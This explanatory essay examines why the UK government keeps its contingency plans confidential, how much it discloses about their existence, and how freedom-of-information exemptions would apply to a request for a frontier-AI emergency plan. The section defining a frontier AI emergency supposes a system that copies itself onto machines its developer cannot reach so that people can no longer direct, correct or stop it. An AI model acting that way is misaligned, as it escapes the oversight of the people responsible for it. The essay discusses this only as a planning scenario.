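# Confidential Government Contingency Plans and the Disclosure of Their Existence

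## What is a government contingency plan, and which parts of it are kept secret?

A contingency plan is a government's plan for an event that may never happen. It sets out who does what, with which powers and in what order. Governments write such plans for floods, pandemics, power failures, terrorist attacks and wars, and they keep many of them secret. On 2 September 2025 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government and supports the prime minister, said that its planning for each potentially catastrophic risk includes an operational plan, and that it had no intention of publishing these plans.

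On 22 July, a member of Parliament asked the Cabinet Office whether it would publish its central response plans for catastrophic risks, and whether it would make the plans or summaries of them available to Parliament. Abena Oppong-Asare, the minister who replied, wrote that planning for each of these risks includes a "concept of operations", which describes how the government would organise and run the response. She called the plans "internal and operational in nature" and wrote that the government did not currently intend to publish them. The exchange appears in *Emergencies* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, an unofficial website that copies the parliamentary record.

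Oppong-Asare did not say whether Parliament could have summaries or what harm publication would do. The phrase "internal and operational" describes a type of document, and it covers plans for a pandemic, where there is no enemy to read the plan, as well as plans for an attack.

In a June 2026 debate, James Frith, a Cabinet Office minister, used "catastrophic" for the highest-impact, "whole-of-system" crises (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's general guide to managing crises, describes these as events with cascading consequences that demand an enormous effort from government and wider society over a long period. The risks rated catastrophic in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) include a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, a national power cut and the loss of drinking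 water.

### The layers of planning in Britain

Planning begins with the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified Cabinet Office document that estimates the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country over the next two to five years. Each entry is based on a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event once highly unlikely versions are excluded. The department responsible for the risk then plans for that scenario. The assessment has a public counterpart, the National Risk Register. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026 and contains 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and 8 are linked scenarios.

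The government publishes the register so that resilience practitioners, businesses and voluntary organisations outside central government can prepare. A care home, for example, cannot plan for a long power cut without some idea of how bad one might be. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK government (2025) described its approach as "transparent by default", meaning that it declassifies and shares information from the assessment except in a small number of highly sensitive areas. It repeats the exception in the guide to the 2026 register, where the passage on conflict and global instability says that some highly sensitive areas are left unpublished or are not listed individually. Readers can therefore tell that the list is incomplete, but not what has been left out.

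Many people outside central government see the classified version too. The government shares it with the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and with local responders in England, including the local resilience forums where police, fire services, councils and health bodies plan together. The Cabinet Office described this sharing in similar terms in the 2023 edition of the register. Presumably the government accepts some risk of a leak in return for better local plans. It shares other assessments less widely, such as the Civil Contingencies Forward Look, a classified document that covers the next six months and circulates across government. The Forward Look would show a reader what officials are worried about now.

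The next layer is general doctrine, the rules for running any crisis whatever its cause. In Britain this is the Amber Book. The government first published it in December 2010 (UK government, *The central government's concept of operations*, 2010), revised one chapter in 2013 and made major changes for the edition of 28 April 2025. The Amber Book divides emergencies among three tiers. Local responders handle most of them. A lead government department steps in when local responders need national coordination or support. The most serious emergencies go to COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), where ministers and officials from many departments manage a crisis together. The book gives guiding thresholds for each tier, and COBR becomes appropriate, for example, when the consequences cascade across several sectors and exceed what the lead department can coordinate. The Prime Minister's Office decides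 whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

The government risks little by publishing the Amber Book, because a text that applies to every kind of crisis reveals little about the response to any particular one. Publication is also useful because the government trains its staff from the book, and local responders and devolved governments need to know how their own arrangements connect with those in London.

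Governments usually do not publish their plans for particular risks. In the UK, each risk has a lead department. HM Treasury, for instance, leads on disruption to critical financial services, and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs leads on the response to significant floods. The UK government wrote in the Resilience Action Plan that it plans, through these departments, for every risk in the classified assessment. The Cabinet Office co-sponsors the planning for catastrophic risks, and Oppong-Asare declined to publish those plans.

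Outsiders could already have inferred that most of the government's contingency plans existed, because the government had committed to planning for every risk and its *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) had been public since January of that year. They could infer a plan for each risk on the register, but not for areas it omitted. A year later, in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office named flooding, pandemics, terror attacks and armed conflict among the risks for which the government uses the risk assessment to develop plans.

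Ministers have handled plans for war in much the same way. In July 2026 Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official in charge of civil contingencies, told a House of Lords committee that the government was in effect rebuilding its "war books", the operational plans for conflict. Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, added that war books were meant to avoid improvising if a conflict came, and that rebuilding them did not mean she expected one at any minute. Lord Peach, a committee member, had asked when they would see the home defence programme, which includes the war books. Neither witness gave a date, according to the transcript, the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026).

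A plan may also depend on legal powers that the government does not use in ordinary times, and officials can draft the necessary orders beforehand. In Britain these powers are public. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make emergency regulations if there is an emergency as the Act defines it and the new provisions are necessary, urgent, appropriate and proportionate. The UK government's Amber Book describes these powers as a last resort and states that no government has ever used them. It assigns the drafting to the lead department as part of the response, and its passage on legislation does not mention texts written in advance.

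Hargreaves told the Lords committee that, traditionally, Parliament passes enabling legislation early and grants wartime powers only when conflict begins. The United States has gone further, with officials drafting presidential orders in advance and keeping them classified. These drafts are more sensitive than a public statute, and of more interest to a legislature, because they would show what the government expects to do, including which freedoms it would restrict first, rather than just what it may do.

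Governments have the strongest case for secrecy over operational details such as sites, contact lists and the exact thresholds at which a plan takes effect. Published doctrine such as the Amber Book gives general thresholds, but the pre-agreed triggers for a specific risk are in activation guides, response plans and concepts of operations. An attacker who knew a trigger precisely could try to stay just below it. Details of sites could help a saboteur, as could the secure database the government is assembling to map critical national infrastructure. Hargreaves told the committee that the database covers ownership and other dependencies as well as physical assets.

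Even so, some operational details are public. The Amber Book lists the conditions for sending an emergency alert to mobile phones: lives are at risk, the situation is urgent, people need to act, and there is a defined area to target. Other arrangements are little known but not secret. Hargreaves told the National Resilience Committee that the government has agreements with broadcasters for emergency broadcasts during a power failure, and that people do not necessarily see such things because nobody uses them from day to day. Eagle's reply, "We do not want you to see it", was a hope that they would never be needed rather than a claim that they are classified.

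The British documents become less public as they become more specific and as fewer outsiders need them to carry out their own roles. No minister has stated this as a rule. The government has given reasons for publishing the register and the Amber Book, but Oppong-Asare said only that the withheld plans are "internal and operational in nature".

### From denial to full text

A government that faces a question about a secret plan can do more than publish or refuse. Its possible replies, from the least open to the most open, are:

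1. Denial. The government states that it has no such plan. The statement may be true. If it is false and people believe it, the plan stays a deep secret, one whose very existence outsiders do not know of and so cannot ask about.
2. Neither confirm nor deny. The government refuses to say whether a plan exists. In the United States this is a Glomar response.
3. Bare acknowledgement. The government states that a plan exists and says nothing about its content. The plan is then a shallow secret: outsiders know that it is there but not what is in it.
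4. Public outline. The government describes the plan in summary, for example which department leads, which powers it would rely on and what it would do first.
5. Redacted text. The government releases the document itself with some passages removed.
6. Full text. The government publishes the whole document.

The September 2025 answer acknowledged the planning but added little detail. Oppong-Asare named the type of document and the departments that sponsor the planning, but didn't disclose any powers, the sequence of steps or anything that would distinguish one plan from another. She wrote that developing a concept of operations is part of the planning for each catastrophic risk. That could be true while several of the documents were still unfinished, so her answer leaves some doubt about how far the work had gone.

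Oppong-Asare referred the member to the Amber Book, which sets out publicly who would lead in a catastrophe and how ministers would take decisions. This arguably serves as a general public outline, but it describes the same arrangements for a pandemic as for a power cut. An outline of a pandemic plan would have to cover matters specific to pandemics, such as who decides whether to close schools and on what evidence. By asking for summaries, the member was in effect asking for outlines of this kind, and the minister gave no separate reply on that point.

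A government can also choose different levels of disclosure for different audiences. It already does this with the risk assessment, giving local responders the classified version and the public the register. Similarly, it could give a plan's full text to those who must carry it out, give Parliament an outline, and tell everyone else only that the plan exists.

### What a frontier AI emergency is

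Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A frontier AI emergency is an event in which such a system, misused or acting on its own, threatens serious harm and calls for urgent government action. This definition excludes gradual effects on jobs or public trust, although the British risk register has so far treated AI as a long-term, "chronic" risk, according to a February 2026 answer by the minister Dan Jarvis in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a case of misuse, people use the system to cause harm, for instance to attack the computers that run a water network or to help design a pathogen. In a case of loss of control, people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system, for instance because it has copied itself onto machines that its developer cannot reach. A water company under attack may be unable to tell at first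 whether a person is directing the system. A plan has to allow for both cases, because police can arrest a person who misuses a system, while stopping a system that acts on its own requires finding the computers it runs on and shutting them down or disconnecting them.

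## Can a government admit that a plan exists without revealing what it says?

A government can usually admit that it has a contingency plan without revealing the plan's contents. The Cabinet Office did this in September 2025, when it acknowledged its plans for catastrophic risks and declined to publish them. Outsiders may still learn something from a plan's existence, because a government that writes one may be worried about the risk. How much they learn depends mostly on how the government chooses what to plan for. If it plans for every risk on a public list, they learn almost nothing when it confirms that it has a plan for one of them.

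### Shallow and deep secrets

The argument for acknowledging plans draws on the distinction between shallow and deep secrets, which the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in *Legal Secrets*, her 1988 book on disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her work but not what anyone said there, the discussion is a shallow secret. It is a deep secret if she does not know about the meeting at all. Scheppele thought that the law should presume deep secrets to be unjust, because people cannot decide whether to look for information they do not know exists.

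Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) applied the distinction to governments. He treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. In the deepest secrets, a small group of similarly placed officials hides something from the public and the rest of government, so nobody else can check or influence it. In the shallowest, ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is. A plan that ministers share with the legislature but not with the public lies in between.

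Pozen would still call a secret deep if the public learned of it only after officials had acted on it, because by then nobody could change the policy. A contingency plan may sit unused for decades, which gives outsiders time to learn that it exists and debate it before officials act on it.

Pozen's practical case against deep secrecy is that it adds little to the protection shallow secrecy already gives. Officials discussing options need to know that their words will stay private, but they rarely need to hide that they met. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in closed conferences, and this does not seem to stop them from deliberating. Similarly, officials drafting a pandemic plan can write frankly about overwhelmed hospitals or unpopular restrictions as long as the text stays confidential. Disclosing that the plan exists also lets epidemiologists who would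 not otherwise have known about it offer advice.

Pozen adds, more tentatively, that deep secrets may be more likely to leak. An official who objects to a programme that hardly anyone knows about may be unable to argue the matter with colleagues in other departments, and may see no option except the press. He gives the example of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme under President George W. Bush.

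A bare acknowledgement does not always make a secret shallow, however. Pozen points out that a secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes what officials are hiding. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was making secret military plans, but this gave them no warning that it would carry out radiation experiments on human subjects. Similarly, a minister who says that there is a pandemic plan leads people to expect measures involving hospitals and vaccines. If the plan also provided for soldiers to seal off whole towns, that provision would remain close to a deep secret, because nobody would think to ask about it.

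### What an acknowledgement lets citizens judge

Citizens in a democracy cannot approve a secret policy without hearing about it, and hearing about it may ruin the policy. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) proposed debating whether the policy should be secret, rather than the policy itself. The article *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* finds two separate grounds for secrecy in his argument, necessity and what Thompson calls "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The second means that the public knows that the government is keeping a secret, and on what terms, and can dispute the decision to keep it.

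Thompson had already worked out a version of this test with Amy Gutmann in their 1996 book *Democracy and Disagreement*. They allowed a government to keep the details of a policy secret if citizens knew what the policy was and that some details were secret. Citizens also had to have a chance to decide in advance whether the policy was justified, and to review the details after the government had carried it out.

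Acknowledging only that a plan exists passes part of this test. Once people know that a pandemic plan exists, they can argue about whether it should be secret without having read it. They can also ask for the text, question ministers, and demand after a pandemic to know whether the government followed its plan. Unredacted's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010), written from the point of view of people who file freedom-of-information requests, points out that it is hard to request something one does not know exists.

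The other part of Gutmann and Thompson's test is harder to meet, because it requires citizens to know the policy itself, not only that a plan exists. If a plan provides for detaining people without trial, the government would have to say that it contemplates such detention, though not whom it would detain or where. Acknowledging a plan also does not show how good it is, since a minister can truthfully give the same answer about a plan that officials rehearse every year and one that nobody has opened for ten years. Nor does it show that the plan is lawful. Condon argues in an article on secrecy and illegality that shallow secrets can conceal illegal conduct too.

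A more basic objection is that even debating the reasons for secrecy can do damage. Sagar (2007), in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, points to secrets whose existence a government can neither confirm nor deny without harming the intelligence work behind them. In practice, the executive judges how much harm a public explanation would do, and it is also the body that citizens want to check. It can decline to explain itself or give reasons too general to test. Sagar's example is the budget of the American intelligence agencies. Officials had refused for decades to release even the most general information about it, and he doubted that citizens could restrain abuses when they knew only that a budget of unknown size existed.

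Sagar limits his argument to secrecy that protects intelligence and explicitly excludes secrecy about domestic policy. His objection therefore applies far more to plans for war or terrorism than to plans for floods, pandemics and power cuts. A minister can, for example, explain why a flood plan is confidential without helping an enemy.

His doubt about what citizens can do with so little information is more widely relevant, and it suggests that governments should disclose somewhat more than a plan's existence. Pozen proposes that legislatures require the executive to disclose what types of activity it has undertaken, why, and under which legal authorities, while keeping the specifics secret. He mentions Sweden's official register of documents and suggests, as a more modest step, that departments list the types of plans they produce. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, similarly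 distinguishes rules from their implementation. She argues that governments can nearly always publish rules, because rules apply generally and do not contain the names, dates and targets that make an operation vulnerable. For a contingency plan, this would mean publishing the powers it relies on and withholding the sites and contact lists.

### What the existence of a plan gives away

The case against acknowledging that a plan exists starts from the fact that governments do not choose at random which threats to plan for. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that the government considers a particular threat serious. They also believe that it writes a plan for 90% of the threats it considers serious and for 30% of the others, perhaps because a department had spare staff or a minister asked for one.

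Suppose a government faces 1,000 threats of this kind. It judges 200 of them serious and has plans for 180 of those. It judges the other 800 less serious and has plans for 240 of them. Of its 420 plans, 180, or about 43%, concern threats it judges serious. An outsider who learns that a plan exists for a particular threat should therefore raise the estimated chance that the government judges it serious from 20% to about 43%. An outsider who learns that there is no plan should lower that estimate to about 3%, because the government judges only 20 of the 580 threats without plans serious. An attacker might find it more useful to learn that there is no plan than to learn that there is one.

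The result changes if the government plans for every risk on a list. It then has plans for all 200 serious threats and all 800 others, so an outsider who hears that one of these plans exists still has only the original 20% estimate that the threat is serious. Nearly uniform planning has almost the same effect. If the government planned for 95% of serious threats and 85% of the rest, an acknowledgement would raise the estimate only to about 22%. Acknowledging a routine plan reveals little because the plan would probably exist whatever the government thought of the threat.

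Confirming that a plan exists reveals little if outsiders already know that the government has listed the risk. In Britain, most of the list is public in the National Risk Register. Confirming a plan for a risk that appears only in the classified version would reveal that the risk is on the list. Confirmation is also harder for a government that has only just begun to plan for a new kind of threat, such as a frontier AI emergency, because it cannot yet describe the planning as routine.

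Other facts about a plan can be informative even when its existence is not. If a department revises its plans every five years and then rewrites one of them after six months, people will want to know why. Dame Angela Eagle tried to prevent this kind of inference when she gave an assurance that rebuilding the war books did not mean she expected a conflict.

Revealing that a plan exists matters only if someone can exploit what it suggests about the government's expectations. Knowing that officials have planned for a flood doesn't help anyone make the flood worse. But a hostile state that learned of a plan to defend a particular island might conclude that the government expected an attack there, and could change its own plans.

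### Refusing to confirm or deny

A government can refuse to say whether a plan exists. British freedom-of-information law requires an authority to confirm or deny that it holds requested information, so such a refusal needs a legal ground. The government must also refuse consistently, or its refusals will not conceal whether a plan exists.

If the government says "we have no plan" whenever that is true and refuses to comment at other times, anyone who notices the pattern will take a refusal to mean that a plan exists. In the example above, a refusal would then raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the government judges the threat serious from 20% to 43%, just as if a minister had confirmed the plan. The government reveals somewhat less if it also refuses to comment on half of the threats for which it has no plan. It then refuses 710 times in 1,000, and a plan exists in 420 of those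 cases. A refusal now raises the estimated chance of a plan from 42% to 59%, and the estimated chance that the government judges the threat serious from 20% to 27%. The latter estimate stays at 20% only if the government refuses every time.

It is hard for a government to refuse consistently to say whether a plan exists. Ministers must refuse to answer even when an honest "no" would help them, for instance when there is a false rumour that they are about to ration petrol. Every department must follow the same practice, because a journalist can put the same question to several of them and compare the replies. Successive governments must follow it too, because if one minister denies that a plan exists and the next refuses to comment, people will suspect that somebody has written one since.

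The government can at least be open about its policy on disclosure. If it announces that it never comments on whether it has plans of a certain type, and explains why, citizens can debate that policy without learning whether a particular plan exists. This provides some of the publicity that Thompson wanted.

*Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) describes an example from outside contingency planning. The Polish government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons in Poland between 2002 and 2004. Polish leaders regarded the alliance with the United States as a guarantee against Russia, and the government claimed that national security required secrecy. The prisons' existence was itself the sensitive fact, so the government could not have protected it by acknowledging the prisons and withholding the details. But the refusal also kept Poles from debating whether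 their country should host such prisons.

Mokrosinska argues that necessity cannot give a government democratic authority to keep a secret, although it may sometimes vindicate an official who keeps one without that authority. One of her reasons is that people often disagree about whether a situation is a case of necessity, and secrecy prevents them from debating it.

### The mosaic argument

Governments also defend silence with the mosaic argument, which holds that harmless facts can become harmful in combination. Pozen calls combining such facts a basic precept of intelligence gathering, which the United States and its enemies use against each other. He quotes *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), in which an American appeals court said that seemingly innocuous pieces of information can show "with startling clarity how the unseen whole must operate".

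In an invented example, a government acknowledges that it has a plan for a national power cut and names the department in charge. That department advertises a contract to store diesel at a certain port. The minutes of a council meeting mention an exercise with fuel tankers on a particular weekend, and a haulage firm uses its newsletter to thank the drivers who took part. Someone who reads all four has a good idea of where the emergency fuel is and who would move it. The contract notice reveals the site, while the acknowledgement contributes the least, since it mainly shows that there is something to look for.

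The argument's weakness is that it has no natural limit. Almost any fact could be the missing piece, so the argument could justify withholding the Amber Book or a list of government buildings as easily as a plan. Outsiders also find it hard to rebut because they do not know what the other pieces are. Pozen notes that citizens and allies assemble mosaics too, so withholding facts can also prevent discoveries that would help the government. For example, an engineer might notice from public documents that two departments are relying on the same stock of generators.

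The argument for withholding a fact is more persuasive when officials can explain what they fear people would conclude from it and how it would add to what is already public. On that basis, a government would have trouble refusing to confirm that it has a plan for a risk it has publicly listed. It would have better grounds for withholding the number of fuel depots, even if releasing the number would not reveal their addresses.

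Some officials fear the questions that follow a disclosure more than the inferences people might draw from it. Sagar quotes William Colby, a former head of the CIA, who told Congress that publishing a single figure for the intelligence budget would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon reach the details of the agencies' activities. A government can resist this kind of political pressure, as the Cabinet Office did when a member of Parliament asked about summaries of its plans.

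### Plans whose existence is the sensitive fact

Thompson accepted that debating a policy's secrecy would sometimes destroy the policy. Pozen quotes his concession that "some policies and processes require obscurity", notes that Thompson gave no examples, and supplies two. One is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, where any hint would put the target on guard. The other is the outbreak of an unknown virus in one part of the United States. Health officials who did not yet know how dangerous it was might say nothing for a time, for fear of causing panic and stigmatising those infected.

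Even in the second example, the officials are hiding the outbreak. They could have announced years earlier that they had a procedure for unknown viruses without frightening anybody. Pozen also doubts that they should decide alone whether to hide the outbreak. Health officials know more about viruses than other people do, but they have no special expertise in weighing a possible panic against the public's wish to take its own precautions.

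The question is harder for economic policy. Mokrosinska lists currency devaluation among the measures that governments say they can carry out only in secret. A plan to leave the euro would raise the same problem more severely, because people with savings in the country's banks would expect the government to convert their euros into a weaker national currency. Suppose a saver has €10,000 and the new currency would lose 30% of its value, so she would lose €3,000. If she thinks the chance of an exit is 2%, her expected loss is €60, and she may not bother to open an account abroad. If news of a plan raises the chance to 5%, her expected loss is €150, and she may decide to move the money. If enough savers do this, the banks run short of cash and an exit becomes more likely. News of a plan can have this effect even if it does not include a date or an exchange rate.

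Routine planning would help in principle. If every finance ministry in the euro area kept an exit plan as a matter of course, people could infer little about a government's intentions from the existence of its plan. But the first ministry to announce such a plan would alarm its own savers. A government could instead acknowledge a broader category that includes the exit plan, such as plans for severe disruption to banks and payments. This protects the savings system, but as Pozen's point about description makes clear, a more general acknowledgement gives people less notice of the specific plan.

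A secret plan to convert the currency also seems to fail Immanuel Kant's test of political morality, under which a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if publicity would defeat it. Publicity would certainly defeat such a plan, yet it seems odd to call a finance ministry unjust for trying to prevent a run on the banks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the test as a hypothetical one about what an ideal, rational public would accept, which does not necessarily require actual publicity. On that reading, a government could perhaps publicly defend a general rule, such as one allowing the finance ministry to prepare in secret for a change of currency, without saying whether the ministry has done so.

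Disclosing that a plan exists can also embarrass a government during a referendum. Suppose a government calls a vote on leaving an international organisation and campaigns to stay in. If news gets out that officials have written a plan for leaving, voters may conclude that ministers expect to lose, and the other side can say that even the government thinks leaving is workable. Ministers might avoid the embarrassment by forbidding officials to plan, but the country would then have no plan if it voted to leave. Disclosure would mostly harm the government's campaign, which is a poor reason to leave the public unprepared. The government could avoid most of that harm by announcing before the campaign that officials would prepare for either result, because the plan would then exist whatever ministers thought of their chances.

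## What do British and other freedom-of-information laws allow governments to withhold?

British law allows a government to withhold much of a contingency plan, but refusing to say whether it has the plan needs separate justification. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000) entitles anyone who requests information from a public authority to be told in writing whether the authority holds it (section 1(1)(a)) and, if so, to receive it (section 1(1)(b)). The authority's obligation to say whether it holds the information is called the "duty to confirm or deny".

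The duty covers only information that an authority holds, so a department can truthfully answer "not held" even if another department has the plan.

Both duties are subject to exemptions, which are grounds for withholding information. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, explains in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information* that every exemption except section 21 has one rule for withholding the content and another for refusing to confirm or deny holding it. Section 21 covers information that the requester can already get elsewhere. The ICO tells officials to decide whether they can confirm holding the information before they consider supplying it, and says that in most cases they should be able to confirm that they hold it.

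Many of the Act's exemptions also require a public interest test. To withhold information, an authority must show that the public interest in keeping the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure. To refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information, it must show that the public interest in silence outweighs the public interest in knowing whether it does.

The Cabinet Office confused the two tests in *Savic*, which the Upper Tribunal decided in 2016. The requester had asked for Cabinet records of an announced decision to begin a military air campaign. The Cabinet Office refused to say whether it held any, arguing that disclosing what ministers had said to each other would cause harm. The tribunal rejected the argument because that harm would come from revealing the records' content, not from revealing that the Cabinet had discussed the subject.

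*Savic* matters for contingency plans because the most persuasive reasons for keeping them secret usually concern their contents. A department cannot refuse to say whether it has an AI emergency plan merely because the plan lists computers that an attacker would like to find. It has to show that answering "yes" or "no" would itself do harm.

### The exemptions that matter for emergency plans

Officials would be most likely to consider six exemptions for an emergency plan, and a seventh, for defence, if the plan concerned war.

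| Exemption | What it covers | When an authority may refuse to confirm or deny | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 23, security bodies | Information that comes from, or relates to, bodies such as MI5 and GCHQ | Answering would itself disclose such information | No |
| Section 24, national security | Other information, where withholding it is required to safeguard national security | Silence is required for the same purpose | Yes |
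| Section 31, law enforcement | Information whose disclosure would be likely to prejudice, for example, the prevention of crime | Answering would be likely to have the same effect | Yes |
| Section 35, policy formulation | Information relating to the development of government policy or to communications between ministers | The information is of this kind, or would be if the authority held it | Yes |
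| Section 36, conduct of public affairs | Information whose disclosure would be likely to inhibit frank advice or otherwise disrupt public business | A "qualified person" reasonably thinks that answering would have such an effect | Yes, except for information held by Parliament |
| Section 38, health and safety | Information whose disclosure would be likely to endanger someone | Answering would be likely to endanger someone | Yes |

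Abena Oppong-Asare declined to publish the plans for catastrophic risks, describing them as "internal and operational in nature", which is not a ground on this list. She was answering a parliamentary question, to which the Act does not apply. If the same question came as a freedom-of-information request, an official would have to find a ground in the Act for refusing it.

Section 23 is an absolute exemption, so no public interest argument can overcome it once it applies. It covers information that relates to any of the listed bodies or that one of them supplied "directly or indirectly". The list includes MI5, MI6, GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the special forces and the National Crime Agency, but not the Cabinet Office or the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI. A plan by either department would not fall under section 23 simply because it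 dealt with a security threat, although any passages GCHQ had written for it would.

The phrase "relates to" in section 23 can be read broadly. In *Rosenbaum* (2021), a requester asked the Metropolitan Police what its Special Branch had held on a far-right party in the 1970s and 1980s. The Upper Tribunal accepted that even a yes or no would reveal information relating to MI5, which cooperates closely with the police unit that took over Special Branch's work. Section 23 has also protected government emergency work. Newspapers reported that GCHQ had placed a team inside the Cabinet Office to advise the prime minister on threats arising from Covid-19, and the Commissioner allowed the Cabinet Office to refuse to confirm or deny holding information about it (*Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2022)).

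Section 24 is probably the most important exemption for contingency plans. It requires a public interest test, but the threshold for using it is fairly low. The Commissioner reads "required" as "reasonably necessary", so there must be a risk of harm to national security, but the authority need not prove a specific, direct or imminent threat. Tribunals define national security broadly, as the security of the country and its people, including its democracy and legal system. The section could therefore presumably cover a plan for an AI system that acted on its own rather than for a hostile state.

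Departments have an extra reason to stay silent because citing section 23 to withhold a document reveals that a security body is involved, and citing only section 24 reveals that none is. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* notes that this has led authorities to refuse to confirm or deny holding information even when they clearly hold it. A department could therefore refuse to confirm that a plan exists even if nobody there considers its existence sensitive.

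Section 31 would suit passages about catching people who misuse an AI system, such as how police would trace them. The ICO's *Can we use this exemption to neither confirm nor deny?* advises that an authority withholding information under this section must usually still confirm that it holds the information. When someone asked the Department for International Development about the number, nature and effects of cyber-attacks on it, the department refused to confirm or deny holding anything. The Commissioner allowed this for the second part of the request but not the first (*Department for International Development (Central Government)*, 2018).

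Officials can use section 35 without showing any harm, because it covers a whole category of information. Whether they can withhold the information then depends on the public interest test. The exemption fits a plan that ministers are still debating better than one they have settled. However, in the ICO's *Cabinet Office* (2021), the Commissioner allowed the government to use it to withhold papers from Exercise Cygnus, a completed pandemic rehearsal.

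Section 36 is a fallback for government information that section 35 does not cover. It depends on the reasonable opinion of a qualified person, and in a government department any minister qualifies. The minister's opinion establishes only that the exemption applies, so it is not a veto on disclosure. In the Upper Tribunal's *Cabinet Office v ICO* (2025), the judge found that the Cabinet Office had applied section 36 correctly but ordered it to disclose the information, with most names removed, because the public interest favoured disclosure.

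Two tribunal rulings on section 38 illustrate what an authority must prove. Solicitors Journal's *Williams v Information Commissioner* describes one, which concerned a request for taxi invoices for asylum seekers at a particular hotel. The Home Office would not say whether it held any, because an answer would have shown whether asylum seekers lived there. A senior official gave evidence of assaults and threats at such sites between 2023 and 2025, including attacks during the summer 2024 riots, and the First-tier Tribunal upheld the refusal.

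The Home Office lost a similar argument about audits of an animal research facility. It showed that people in the field can face intimidation, but not that confirming or denying the existence of the audit records would make matters worse. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deborah Cox v The Information Commissioner*, the tribunal required evidence of a causal link between answering and a real and significant risk to someone, and general hostility was not enough. By the same reasoning, a department that cited section 38 would need to explain who would be in more danger once people knew it had an AI emergency plan, and it is hard to think of anyone who would be.

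### What a ministerial certificate does

Under sections 23 and 24, a certificate is conclusive evidence that the exemption applies, but only a Cabinet minister or one of three senior law officers can sign one. A section 23 certificate establishes that the information came from, or relates to, a listed security body. A section 24 certificate establishes that national security requires the exemption. It can describe the information in general terms and cover information that does not yet exist, so one certificate could in principle cover all future versions of a plan.

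A national security certificate may cover only a plan's contents, or both the contents and the duty to confirm or deny. A minister can therefore certify that the contents must stay secret while leaving officials free to acknowledge that the plan exists.

*Freedom of Information exemptions*, by the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, a London council, describes a section 23 certificate as conclusive proof that the exemption is justified, subject to a separate appeals mechanism. That is accurate for section 23, which is an absolute exemption. A section 24 certificate is less decisive because the public interest test still applies. The Commissioner must accept that national security requires secrecy but can still consider whether the public interest in disclosure is greater. The requester would win at that point only in an unusual case.

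### An imagined request for an AI emergency plan

Suppose a journalist asks DSIT whether it holds a plan for responding to an AI system that its developer can no longer control, and requests a copy if it does. An official must work through the following steps, normally within 20 working days.

1. Check that the request is valid. It must be in writing, give a name and an address for correspondence, and describe the information. This one does. If it had asked for "everything on AI risk", the official could have asked the journalist to be more specific.

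2. Work out what "yes" and "no" would each reveal. The official can do this before finding out whether the department has the plan, because the ICO allows authorities to refuse on the basis of information they might hold. "Yes" would reveal that DSIT takes loss of control seriously enough to plan for it. "No" would reveal that it has no such plan, which could interest someone who hoped to exploit a slow response.

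3. Check what the government has already said officially. In February 2026, Dan Jarvis stated that DSIT's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to the written answer on Parallel Parliament. The department could hardly refuse to confirm that it holds the register. A register entry is not a response plan, so the statement does not settle the journalist's question, but it does reduce what a "yes" would add.

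4. Choose an exemption from the duty to confirm or deny, if one applies, and weigh the public interest in answering. For section 24(2), the official needs to show only that either a confirmation or a denial would be likely to harm national security. DSIT could therefore point to the harm that a hypothetical "no" would do even if the true answer were "yes". When officials weigh the public interest at this step, they must leave out anything about the plan's content.

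5. If the department confirms that it holds the plan, go through the text. The Act exempts information only "to the extent" that an exemption applies, so the official has to consider redactions as well as a complete refusal. GCHQ's contribution would come out under section 23, and a list of critical data centres would probably come out under section 24. It would be much harder to justify removing a paragraph that named the lead department or cited the Civil Contingencies Act, since both are matters of public record.

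6. Write the refusal notice. It must name each exemption, explain why it applies and, where there is a public interest test, give the reasons for the result. The official can leave out any explanation that would itself disclose exempt information.

The ICO advises that a narrow, specific request is more likely to justify a refusal to confirm or deny than a general one. If the journalist asked instead for "the threshold at which ministers would cut power to a data centre", confirming that the information was held would reveal that the plan provides for cutting power. A requester who wants an acknowledgement is therefore more likely to get one by first asking, in general terms, whether there is a plan.

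An authority can also confirm that it holds some information but refuse to say whether it holds other information. The ICO expects this to be rare, but it approved such an answer to a request about the legality of the marriage between the then Prince of Wales and Camilla Parker Bowles. The Ministry of Justice confirmed that it held some legal material but refused to say whether this included advice from the government's law officers. DSIT could similarly acknowledge its plan but refuse to say whether the plan has a section on the special forces.

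Even security documents may be released with redactions rather than withheld in full. In a case the ICO (2025) decided in November, DSIT at first withheld an entire report under section 24. It released a redacted version during the investigation, and the Commissioner upheld the redactions. The requester therefore got most of what the complaint could have achieved before the Commissioner ruled.

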